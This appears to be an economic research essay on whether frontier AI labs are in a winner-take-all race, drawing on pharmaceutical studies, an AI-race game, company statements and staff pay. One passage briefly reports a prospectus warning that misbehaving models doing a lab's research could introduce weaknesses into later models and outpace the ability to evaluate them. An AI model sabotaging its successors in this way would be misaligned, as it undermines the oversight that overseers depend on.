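Patent records show the outcome of a race, but not whether the companies were watching each other during it. Cockburn and Henderson (1994) studied this in *Racing to Invest?*, using confidential data from ten large drug companies over more than 17 years. The data covered individual research programmes, such as the search for a particular type of blood pressure drug. The ten companies accounted for about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research, according to Cockburn's later chapter on the work in *Risk and Return in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Sussex and Marchant, 1999).

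Cockburn compared a winner-take-all race to a gold rush, in which everyone hurries to wherever gold is found and each nugget one prospector finds leaves fewer for the others. If drug companies were racing this way, a company should spend more on a programme when its rivals do, and its research should become less productive when theirs succeeds.

Neither happened. The best predictor of a company's spending on a programme was what it had spent the year before, and its rivals' spending made almost no difference. The researchers tracked the 100 most cited life sciences papers each year to allow for scientific news that might lead every company to spend more at once. They measured productivity by important patents per dollar of research, and found that success spread between companies. A company whose rivals were 10% more productive than average was about 2% more productive itself.

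Cockburn concluded that drug research offers many prizes instead of one. After Squibb patented the blood pressure drug captopril in 1977, other companies developed at least 11 more drugs of the same type. Patients respond differently to different drugs, so the later ones may have been useful as well as profitable, although critics call developing such similar drugs wasteful.

The evidence against racing is weaker than it looks. Cockburn pointed out that if one company gets far enough ahead in a race, the others may give up, and then their spending wouldn't move together either. The second result is harder to reconcile with a race, but companies can learn from each other's research and still compete for a market that only one of them will win. The study also covers only the discovery of promising drugs, not the much later stage of testing them in patients, where companies might behave differently.

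### Racing for points

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the prizes, so the value of second place is known. Thompson and Kuhn mention a 2002 experiment by Daniel Zizzo in which 36 people played a version of Harris and Vickers's race. The results gave the theory limited support. More recently, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a game about AI development. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues describe that experiment and repeat the game with language models.

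Two players each run an AI company. In every round, they choose at the same time between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. They also earn points each round, and unsafe development earns more whatever the other player chooses. If both are safe, each gets 1 point, and if both are unsafe, each gets 2. If they choose differently, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe player gets 0.6. The game has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

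Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split them. But the winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser never faces this risk and keeps the points from each round.

Second place is therefore worth very little. In a nine-round game between a player who is always safe and one who is always unsafe, the safe player ends with 5.4 points and the unsafe player with 121.6, barring a setback. That makes s about 0.04. These are the expected scores over nine rounds for players who never change their minds:

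| Rival's choice | Player's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At the two higher risk levels, two safe players do much better than two unsafe ones. But a player whose rival is always unsafe still does better by being unsafe too, even at 90%. If the rival is always safe, a player can win the whole prize with a single unsafe round. At the highest risk level, that round carries a 10% chance of losing everything but raises the player's expected score from 59 to about 99.

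Domingos and Han's theoretical model predicts that the most common strategy will change with the risk. At 10% risk, players should play unsafe every time. At 60%, they should start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, start safe and then copy the rival. In their main planned test, Domingos and Han found no clear difference between people's behaviour at 60% and at 90%. In a more exploratory analysis, people's unsafe choices were related to the rival's previous move, whether they were ahead or behind, and their own first-round choice.

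Pham and colleagues tested seven language models in games with two to five players. The models had no common strategy. Two models could choose unsafe development about equally often and still respond quite differently to a rival's moves or to falling behind. Adding players had no consistent effect.

The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues asked them 41 questions about it and found that a model could remember the rules well but still lose track of the state of play or miscalculate its expected score. Giving the models correct arithmetic could change their later choices, as could changing how they entered their answers, even though the rules stayed the same. Their play is therefore poor evidence of how people running a company would behave.

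The experimenters put the winner's prize into the game, so the results can show only how players respond to such a prize, not whether AI companies face one. A more useful version would vary the prize for second place. Suppose the loser also received 40 points, and tied players split the combined 140. With a maximum risk of 60% and a rival who is always unsafe, staying safe would be worth 45.4 points and matching the rival 35.2, compared with 5.4 and 27.2 under the original rules. The second prize would make staying safe the better choice, and an experiment could test whether people notice.

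### Designs for AI

Hill and Stein's method could work for AI models. A researcher would look for two labs that released models with nearly equal test scores a few weeks apart, where the second lab had finished training before the first lab's release, and track how much business each model attracted. If both labs had 30% of customers' spending beforehand, and the first rose to 40% and the second to 35%, the second release would have gained half as much as the first.

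But labs choose their release dates, whereas the biologists had little control over theirs once they submitted a paper. A lab might rush out a weak model to beat a rival, or hold back a strong one until it could serve more customers. There would also be dozens of races at best, not 1,611, and a new model might replace both competitors before the effects were clear. Hill and Stein's results on reputation suggest comparing each lab with its own earlier sales, since a famous lab may do well even when it is late. The answer would also apply only to today's market, because no lab has yet won the race to recursive self-improvement.

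Cockburn and Henderson's test would be harder to repeat for AI labs, because it needs spending on each line of research, which labs keep secret. Listed companies publish their total spending every quarter, but those totals could easily mislead, because every lab may buy more chips after the same technical advance without reacting to its rivals.

An anonymous survey would be much cheaper. Researchers could ask lab employees to imagine that a rival had released an equally good model a month before theirs and earned $100 million from it, and then ask how much they would expect their own model to earn. Comparing the answers with what happened after real releases would show whether people in AI underestimate second place as badly as the biologists did.

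## What company leaders and securities filings say

Leaders of AI companies usually talk about winning and losing in front of investors, customers or governments, so their statements reflect what they want those people to think as well as what they believe. The biologists in Hill and Stein's survey, by contrast, answered anonymously and had nothing to sell.

### Too far ahead to catch

In 2023, while seeking money to train a model far larger than any that existed, Anthropic told potential investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. It predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

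Anthropic wrote of "companies", in the plural, so it may not have been describing a race with a single winner. Suppose four companies end up with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of an industry's profits, and everyone else gets nothing. Second place is then worth three-quarters of first, so s is 0.75. A company in fifth place would be desperate to get into the top four, while the one in second would have a much milder reason to move up. The plural may just be loose phrasing, but the pitch is still better evidence that Anthropic expected latecomers to be shut out than that it expected second place to be worthless.

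So far the prediction looks too strong. The models of 2025 and 2026 are out, and Epoch AI estimates that the best freely downloadable models are still close behind. In NPR's *Anthropic is preparing to go public* (2026), the technology journalist Casey Newton said that Anthropic had arguably had the best model for most of the past year or two, but that its many competitors' models kept improving. But the "subsequent cycles" have only just begun, and a newcomer would now need far more money than in 2023.

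Anthropic also had an obvious reason to make the claim, because an investor who believed it would have to invest quickly, before the leading group pulled away.

### How big the prize is

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. Many of the boldest statements in it are about the size of V. The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* quotes the company's prediction that AI will change every part of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the company also valued the work knowledge workers did worldwide in 2025 at more than $40 trillion.

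Suppose two AI companies eventually earned combined profits of 5% of that figure, or $2 trillion a year. If s were 0.7, the leader would get about $1.18 trillion and the runner-up about $820 billion. The runner-up would be one of the most profitable companies in history, and moving up to first would still be worth more than $350 billion a year.

Whether AI can earn anything like that is uncertain. Cabot Wealth looked at the customer case studies in the prospectus and found the results impressive in software, cybersecurity and life sciences, but not in other industries.

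The comparison with electricity and semiconductors does not support a low s. Scott Alexander used electricity and computers as examples of technologies that nobody won. Anthropic comes closer to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage with another phrase, "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings", quoted in the Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. But that phrase describes how much AI could do, and several companies could have AI that powerful.

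Cabot Wealth describes Anthropic's plans in starker terms, calling its spending "increasingly an all-or-nothing bet" on AI and citing a headline from The Verge about building God or dying in the attempt. An all-or-nothing bet is different from a winner-take-all race, because the first- and second-placed companies could both go bankrupt if AI disappoints, or both become enormously rich if it succeeds.

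### Self-improvement and losing to rivals

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets out the steps towards what the company calls "closing the loop", the point at which AI can build its own successors. The steps run from engineers writing code on laptops, to AI agents that can work for hours, to agents that build and train new models, when Claude could continuously improve itself. Anthropic dates the last step only as "20XX?" and says full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. It reported that its engineers were already shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025.

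The prospectus goes further, if Mowshowitz's paraphrase is fair and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it closes the loop. But that claim compares reaching self-improvement with never reaching it, so it is consistent with either a high or a low s. If getting there first were worth 100, getting there second 60 and never getting there 5, Anthropic would be right that it had to close the loop, though s would be 0.6. It would be equally right if getting there second were also worth only 5, which would put s at 0.05.

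Many of the passages that journalists have quoted word for word treat self-improvement as a hazard. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misbehaving models could introduce weaknesses into later ones. Anthropic also warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. These warnings support Katja Grace's argument that a company that rushes to finish first may not benefit from winning.

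Two other warnings concern how much of the prize a winner could keep. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the risks that stood out. If a government might take over the winner, first place is worth less to shareholders and second place relatively more, as long as the government leaves the runner-up alone. Boston 25 News quotes Anthropic's concern that a serious accident involving any company's frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, so a careless company in second place could ruin the market for the leader.

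Anthropic described today's market differently in a draft of its prospectus, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It wrote that new models drive usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. If a company has to keep renewing its lead, its rivals have repeated chances to take it. Suppose two labs swap places every six months, and whichever is ahead takes 70% of sales. At any moment the second lab earns 43% as much as the first, but over several years the two earn the same. A lab in this market could compete hard on every release without thinking that any single one would decide the winner.

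### Spending too little or too much

In July 2024, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, told investors that underinvesting in AI was a much greater risk for the company than overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said on a podcast in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow could leave Meta poorly positioned for the most important technology in history.

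Company leaders could make these statements without believing that second place is worthless. Suppose an extra $200 billion would raise a company's chance of finishing first by ten percentage points. Spending it is worthwhile if the gap in value between first and second place, (1 − s)V, is more than $2 trillion. If second place is worth nothing (s = 0), V has to be above $2 trillion. If second place is worth 70% as much as first (s = 0.7), V has to be above about $6.7 trillion. Someone who expects AI to transform the whole economy could easily believe V is that large, so we can't tell from Zuckerberg's argument whether he thinks s is low or V is high.

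Even a company with no rivals might agree with Pichai. Newton told NPR that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of every dollar of sales, before counting costs such as training new models. If the other 15 cents pays for compute, a company loses 85 cents when it turns away a dollar of business for lack of capacity, and 15 cents when it builds that capacity and never uses it. A company should therefore build whenever the chance of using the capacity is above 15%. The case for building would be weaker if prices fell before the chips arrived.

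Another reason Pichai gave was that Alphabet could use any spare infrastructure elsewhere in its business. This makes overinvesting cheaper for Alphabet than for Anthropic or OpenAI, which have few other uses for a data centre.

When Anthropic was still forecast to break even in 2028, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that businesses should care about "bringing in cash, not setting cash on fire", and suggested that some rivals would take on too much debt by trying to buy so many data centres. But in a letter to investors in Anthropic's prospectus, he and the other founders wrote that the company's own investments might look "irresponsibly large at first glance", according to NPR. By November 2026, Anthropic had $895 billion of commitments running to 2045, according to Cabot Wealth.

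Amodei may have changed his mind, or he may think Anthropic's faster growth makes larger commitments safe. Neither explanation implies that he came to think second place was worth less. As Newton pointed out, labs have to buy compute years in advance, before they know how much customers will want.

### Leaders who expect several winners

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei also described a market with room for several companies. He compared AI to cloud computing and expected perhaps three or four companies to last because entering the industry costs so much. He thought AI models differed more than cloud services do, which would help each company keep its prices up.

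This seems to contradict what his company told investors in 2023, but both statements may simply describe an industry that a few companies dominate and nobody else can enter. Anthropic was trying to get into that group in 2023, and by 2026 it was near the top. Another possible explanation is that he was talking about different prizes, since several companies could share today's market even if the first to reach self-improvement took everything. That seems less likely because the 2023 pitch was about automating the economy, and the passages that became public contain no mention of a single winner.

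In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave Patel a different reason to expect several winners. He argued that businesses would want more than one AI supplier, although consumer markets could sometimes be winner-take-all. On this view, s depends on the customer, and Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, would lose less by coming second than OpenAI, whose best-known product is a consumer app.

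His colleague Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, made an unusually direct case for being second. He told CNBC in April 2025 that Microsoft's strategy was to stay three to six months behind the frontier, because it was cheaper to build a model after others had done it first. Suppose a company that tried to lead would have an even chance of finishing first and would otherwise finish second. Choosing second from the start then gives up (1 − s)V/2 on average. If V is $1 trillion, following makes sense only if it saves more than $500 billion when second place is worth nothing (s = 0), or more than $150 billion when it is worth 70% as much as first (s = 0.7). Suleyman's strategy would be very hard to justify if he thought s was near zero and V was enormous.

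But Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models and owned a large stake in the company, so it had less reason to worry. It was also behind, which gave Suleyman a reason to present following other labs as a choice. In November 2025, he announced a new team to pursue superintelligence.

### Caring who wins

Some leaders value being ahead for reasons other than profit. In 2025, Amodei hoped that Anthropic's growing size would help him influence the industry's direction, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. A runner-up might make a lot of money and still have little say over how the leading company uses its AI.

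Sam Altman had a similar concern before co-founding OpenAI. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which came out years later in a lawsuit, he wrote that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is useful evidence because Altman wasn't writing for the public, though he did want Musk's support.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, OpenAI's enmity, e, was supposed to depend on which rival was winning. If OpenAI trusted that rival, e would be low and second place would be acceptable. If not, OpenAI might race as though s were near zero, even if the runner-up could expect to make a lot of money. The promise is hard to test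 because OpenAI could always decide that a rival didn't qualify.

### How far to trust these statements

A prospectus is in some ways more reliable than a pitch or a podcast, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. But the threat of lawsuits also leads companies to list a great many risks. Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to them, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News. A warning about losing to rivals takes little effort to add and could spare the company an expensive lawsuit.

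In an invented example, 95% of companies that believe s is near zero include such a warning, as do 90% of those that believe it is high. Someone who thought the two beliefs equally likely before reading a company's warning should then put the chance that the company believes s is near zero at about 51%.

The less cautious parts of a prospectus are meant to attract investors. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says that prospectuses usually contain plenty of conjecture and aspiration, and that Anthropic's perhaps went a little further than most. Anthropic declined to comment for the column, citing rules that limit what companies can say before a listing.

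Companies may also want to seem less unusual than they are. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound as normal as it could while still claiming a grand mission, and that it played down the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. If so, it may have understated any belief that it is in a winner-take-all race. It had more reason to exaggerate that belief in 2023, when it was seeking money to catch up with OpenAI.

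Company leaders also speak to governments. According to Big Technology, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly rebuked Amodei over his call for controls on chip exports to China. Such controls could hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's sales, so both men had a commercial interest in the argument, whatever they believed about a race between countries.

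Anthropic has backed some of its claims with money. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz describes contracts that commit Anthropic to pay $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic would be unlikely to sign them unless it expected enormous demand for AI, so they are good evidence that it believes V is large. They are much weaker evidence about s, because a company that expected to share the market with three others would also need a great deal of compute.

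## What labs pay and in what form

The form of pay is a better guide to the runner-up share, s, than its size, because a large enough prize can justify enormous pay whatever second place is worth. Someone who accepts stock instead of cash is betting on how the company will do, and at a trailing lab that bet is much worse if second place is worth nothing.

Suppose an engineer with $1 million in savings receives shares with a market value of $4 million, and the lab has a 20% chance of finishing first. In a winner-take-all race, the shares end up worth $20 million if the lab wins and nothing if it loses. If second place pays well, they might end up worth $8 million if it wins and $3 million if it loses, which makes s 0.375. In both cases, their expected value is $4 million.

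They are not worth $4 million to the engineer, though, because an extra million matters more to someone with one million than to someone with twenty. Economists often describe this with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of a person's wealth is equally welcome. The guaranteed sum c, in millions, that would be as good as the winner-take-all shares then satisfies

ln(1 + c) = 0.2 × ln(21) + 0.8 × ln(1)

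which makes c about 0.84. If second place pays well, the right-hand side becomes 0.2 × ln(9) + 0.8 × ln(4), and c is about 3.7. So the engineer should happily swap the winner-take-all shares for $1 million in cash, but should refuse $3 million for the others.

Paying in shares would therefore be wasteful for a trailing lab in a winner-take-all race. It would give away $4 million in shares that the engineer values at $840,000, when $2 million in cash would leave both better off. Staff would probably demand cash, guaranteed payments or an early chance to sell their shares.

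Other circumstances make the difference much smaller:

| The engineer's situation | Value of the shares if s = 0 | Value if s = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|
| $1m in savings, 20% chance of winning | $0.84m | $3.7m |
| The same, but sells half the shares at the market price | $3.0m | $3.9m |
| $20m in savings, 20% chance of winning | $3.0m | $3.9m |
| $1m in savings, 75% chance of winning | $3.0m | $3.8m |

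Even in a winner-take-all race, staff have little reason to refuse shares if they are already rich, can sell easily or work for a clear leader. The best evidence therefore comes from employees at trailing labs who are not yet rich and can't sell.

### OpenAI's grants, bonuses and share sales

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). A few very large grants could pull this mean well above what a typical employee got. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, reports that OpenAI's average was 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies before they went public. After adjusting for inflation, it was seven times what Google paid in 2003.

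OpenAI's stock-based pay equalled 46.2% of its revenue, compared with 32.6% at Palantir, 14.6% at Google and 5.9% at Facebook before they went public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. But this ratio depends as much on revenue as on pay. OpenAI's figures imply revenue of about $13 billion, and if that doubled while pay stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 23%. OpenAI has told investors to expect its stock-based pay to rise by about $3 billion a year until 2030.

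In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited more than 20 people from OpenAI. Calcalist reports that OpenAI responded in August with one-off bonuses for its research and engineering teams, some worth several million dollars. The bonuses show that OpenAI thought losing staff would hurt it. They don't show whether it feared coming second, since a company would also pay to keep people who were simply hard to replace.

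Later that year, OpenAI stopped making new employees wait six months before any of their shares vested. Under the old rule, someone who left after five months got nothing from a four-year, $6 million grant. Now they would keep about $625,000 of it. The change makes joining OpenAI less risky for people who might leave early if the job doesn't work out, but someone who stays for four years is as exposed as before to OpenAI losing the race.

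Share sales do reduce that exposure. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, counts at least eight at OpenAI in five years, which had brought employees more than $9 billion by June 2026. The October 2025 sale accounted for $6.6 billion of that. More than 600 current and former employees took part, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*.

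The sales are consistent with staff fearing second place, but the sellers had ordinary reasons too. They had to have held their shares for at least two years, so for many this was the first chance to sell since ChatGPT launched. The average seller made about $11 million, and almost anyone with that much money in one company would want to move some of it elsewhere. OpenAI had also raised the limit per seller from $10 million to $30 million because investors wanted to buy more. Staff still sold less than two-thirds of the $10.3 billion that CNBC reported OpenAI had authorised, although the limit may have stopped some from selling more.

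In August 2026, OpenAI let staff sell about $7 billion more in shares. It bought them with its own money, whereas investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank had bought the shares in the previous two sales (Walter, 2026, *OpenAI-Aktie*). A month earlier, Altman had told employees that OpenAI had not had its best twelve months and that this was mostly his own fault. OpenAI could have spent the $7 billion on compute, so it must have thought that giving staff cash was important. Staff may have become less willing to bet everything on its shares, or they may have been expecting a stock market listing and now had to wait longer for one, or both.

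### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026. It spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per employee per month, according to Teknofilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado*. About $1.1 billion of that was stock-based compensation. The rest, which covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to roughly $460,000 per employee per year.

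Anthropic's reported stock compensation expense has been much lower than OpenAI's, but the two are hard to compare. NDTV Profit reports $1.2 billion for 2025, or about $600,000 for each of the roughly 2,000 people Anthropic employed that autumn. That figure excludes restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. Most of these units required both four years of work and a public listing. Anthropic recorded no expense for them before its listing because it could not yet treat the listing as probable. In June 2026, it still had $23.7 billion of expense to record for these units and $3.1 billion for other awards.

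Employees with these units bore a great deal of risk, because the units would have paid nothing if Anthropic had collapsed before it could list. Private companies commonly make units depend on a listing so that staff don't owe tax on shares they can't yet sell. Accepting the risk would be strange for an employee who thought only one lab would survive, but staff might have accepted it without thinking much about the race between labs.

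Anthropic could easily have paid more in cash. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal, more than a hundred times its stock-based pay for the quarter. Wanting to keep staff for four years doesn't explain why it paid in shares, because a company can spread cash bonuses over four years too. Anthropic had other uses for the money, including $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within twelve months. Still, if its staff had valued shares at a fifth of their market price, switching to cash would have saved shareholders a lot of money.

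By 2026, however, Anthropic was one of the leading labs. As the table above shows, an employee of a likely winner would accept shares at a modest discount even if s were zero.

#### The sale that fell short

In April 2026, Anthropic completed a tender offer that let current and former staff sell shares for $25.91 each. They sold about 180 million shares for $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026) reports that investors wanted to buy more, but many employees preferred to keep their shares.

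Suppose investors think a lab has an even chance of winning, and an engineer with $1 million in savings can sell any part of a $4 million holding at the market price. If s is zero, meaning the loser gets nothing, the engineer should keep every share only if they think the lab has at least a 90% chance of winning. If s is 0.375, the threshold is 68%. So employees who believe the loser gets nothing but still keep all their shares must be far more confident than investors that their lab will win.

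But employees had a simpler reason to wait. Inshorts' *Anthropic tender offer falls short as employees hold onto shares* reports that they wanted to hold more shares ahead of the expected listing, and the tender price was the same as in a recent funding round. Anthropic listed seven months later at $83 a share, so those who sold in April gave up about $10 billion between them. Employees who could see sales growing quickly might have concluded that the tender price was too low, whatever they thought about second place.

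Some of them may also have planned to give their shares away. Mowshowitz describes a class of voting shares that Anthropic allocates to employees almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Donors have less reason to avoid risk, because a large charity can do about five times as much good with $20 million as with $4 million. For someone who intends to donate everything, a 20% chance of $20 million is worth about as much as a certain $4 million. So Anthropic's staff may be more willing than most to keep shares in a risky company.

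### What trailing labs offer

In 2024, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, its British subsidiary had 43 employees. The subsidiary's accounts, reported in City AM's *Anthropic*, show that it spent £12.3 million on wages and £9.6 million on share-based pay, or about £286,000 and £223,000 per person. Share-based pay made up about 40% of its staff costs. Two years later, when Anthropic was at or near the front, share-based pay made up about 64% of personnel costs across the whole company.

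The increase is roughly what we would expect if staff became more willing to hold shares as the lab caught up. But it could have many other causes, since the comparison is between one small office and the whole company. It matters more that people at a trailing lab accepted so much of their pay in shares at all. They may have thought second place was worth having, or correctly expected Anthropic to catch up.

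Visa applications give some evidence about cash pay, because American employers have to state the salary when they hire certain foreign workers. Filings from before Meta's recruiting campaign of summer 2025 show these base salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*:

| Lab | Technical staff in the filings | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29 | $200,000–$530,000 |
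| Anthropic | 14 | $300,000–$690,000 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 4 | $450,000–$500,000 |

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had only recently founded Thinking Machines. The two labs that were behind paid higher minimum salaries than OpenAI, as we would expect if the race were winner-take-all. But four people are too few to judge a company's pay by, and a start-up may hire only senior people. The filings also leave out shares. And Anthropic's salaries didn't fall once it had caught up. By late 2026, it was offering senior software engineers between $350,000 and $850,000, according to UA.News' *Anthropic asks candidates about shares falling to zero*.

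### Meta's enormous offers

Meta was behind in 2025 and made the largest offers, though accounts of their size conflict. Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who moved to Meta, denied that he and his colleagues had received such bonuses. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, a package worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description.

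Most offers were much smaller. Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* cites New York Times reporting that elite researchers were more typically offered tens of millions of dollars, mostly in stock they would receive over several years, so the final value would depend on Meta's share price.

Meta's use of stock is weak evidence about s, because Meta earns its money from advertising. If it came third in AI, its shares would probably still be worth a great deal, and staff can sell them on the stock market as soon as they vest. Meta stock is therefore close to the guaranteed pay that staff in a winner-take-all race should want. Google can offer the same protection, but a lab that sells only AI would have to offer more cash or a much larger stake to compete for people who fear coming second.

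The replies to Meta's offers are more informative. Tulloch and his colleagues at Thinking Machines initially turned Meta down, although Tulloch joined a couple of months later. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, also reportedly refused an offer. Both start-ups were tiny compared with OpenAI, so people who chose to keep shares in them either expected to overtake larger rivals, thought a smaller lab could be worth a lot without winning, or cared about something other than money.

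The last explanation is plausible for many researchers. Axios points to their sense of mission and wish to be first to solve a hard problem, and notes that Sutskever promised to protect his staff from short-term commercial pressure. Founders are an unusual group because leaving means giving up control of a company as well as its shares.

Public figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI are much scarcer. The most useful figure would be the percentage of equity each lab offers similar people, because if s were near zero, a trailing lab would have to offer a much larger stake than the leader. Salaries and headline offers don't show those percentages.

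### Why small differences in skill can be worth millions

Researchers might be worth enormous sums even if AI were not a race. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid researchers at frontier labs earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps a hundred times as much as an average early-career academic. It argues that they need not be close to ten times as good as those colleagues to earn this much.

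The argument comes from the economist Sherwin Rosen, who called this the superstar effect. It requires that one person's work can reach a very large market and that several less skilled people can't replace that person. For example, a slightly better singer can sell to millions more listeners, who won't accept two worse singers instead. The effect doesn't apply to plumbers, because even a slightly better one can fix only one sink at a time.

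AI research meets both conditions. A handful of models serve close to a billion people, so one improvement can reach all of them. Labs also have too little compute to test every idea, so knowing which experiments to run is valuable. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at once, where a superstar learns something useful from three and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all learn from the same two experiments.

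Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Even a company with no competitors would want to hire someone whose judgement could save 1% of that, which would be worth $59 million in six months.

Good judgement may also be growing more valuable as AI does more of the routine work. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that in April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, overtook its monthly staff costs, excluding stock. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. An engineer who directs many AI agents has more influence on the result than one who types the code. But if Claude also learns to choose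 experiments well, the same trend could make human researchers less valuable.

Epoch AI says that racing amplifies the superstar effect, because anything that slightly improves a lab's chance of winning a huge prize could be worth a lot. It also points out that researchers know the results of expensive experiments, which helps explain why labs poach from each other instead of promoting their own staff. A rival's unpublished results are useful even to a company that would be content to come second.

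If the superstar effect dominates, pay should rise with the amount of compute each researcher directs. If the race dominates, pay should rise most when two labs are close and fall when one pulls away. In 2025, labs were both buying more compute and competing closely, so that year's pay increases fit both explanations.

### Rich bidders, rising prices and tax

A researcher's value to a lab sets the most the lab would be willing to pay, but actual pay depends on who else is bidding. Suppose a researcher would earn one lab an extra $100 million a year, and the best alternative job pays $1 million. The lab might need to offer only slightly more than $1 million. If a second lab that would gain $60 million from hiring the same person starts bidding, the first has to offer more than $60 million, even though the researcher's work and the value of second place haven't changed.

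Meta's arrival in 2025 may have had this effect. It could pay from its advertising profits, and very few people had built the largest models. Axios notes that similar shortages led to hiring wars over internet engineers in the 1990s and mobile phone experts in the 2000s.

Rising share prices can also make offers look like frantic bidding. Unvested Anthropic shares worth $2 million at the April 2026 price were worth about $6.4 million at the listing price. A rival hiring an engineer who held those shares would have to offer about $6.4 million just to replace what the engineer would lose by leaving. Staff and other holders had about $48 billion in gains on unvested Anthropic options in June 2026, according to figures in IBTimes UK. Those options were very effective at keeping people, even though Anthropic had granted many of them when they were worth far less.

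New recruits face the opposite problem if they receive options when the share price is already high, because an option to buy at that price becomes worthless if the price falls and stays down. Axios points out that Meta's shares were at a record high midway through its recruiting campaign, so its recruits had good reason to negotiate, whatever they thought about AI.

Tax explains some of the sales. In a hypothetical example, an Anthropic employee uses options to buy 100,000 shares for $289,000, or $2.89 each, when they are worth $25.91 each. At a 40% tax rate, the employee owes another $921,000 on the paper gain of $2.3 million, and may be unable to pay it without selling shares. Wilson says this problem puts pressure on private companies to organise sales. Selling a third of the shares to pay the tax would not show which lab the employee expects to win.

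Anthropic's listing makes it easier for staff to sell their shares, but only gradually. Eligible staff have a first-day allowance of 10% of their holdings and can sell another 35% once the company publishes its results for 2026. How quickly they sell may now be more informative than the April tender offer, because they are no longer waiting for a listing. Staff at other labs can also buy Anthropic shares, if their employer's rules allow it, as insurance against that employer losing. This should make them less reluctant to take their pay in shares.

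### When labs refuse to bid

OpenAI responded to Meta's offers in 2025 by paying one-off bonuses. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that Anthropic would not match individual offers, saying it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg had picked them. Anthropic assigned each employee to a level that determined their pay, and it didn't negotiate. *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) reports that this policy was still in place in August 2026.

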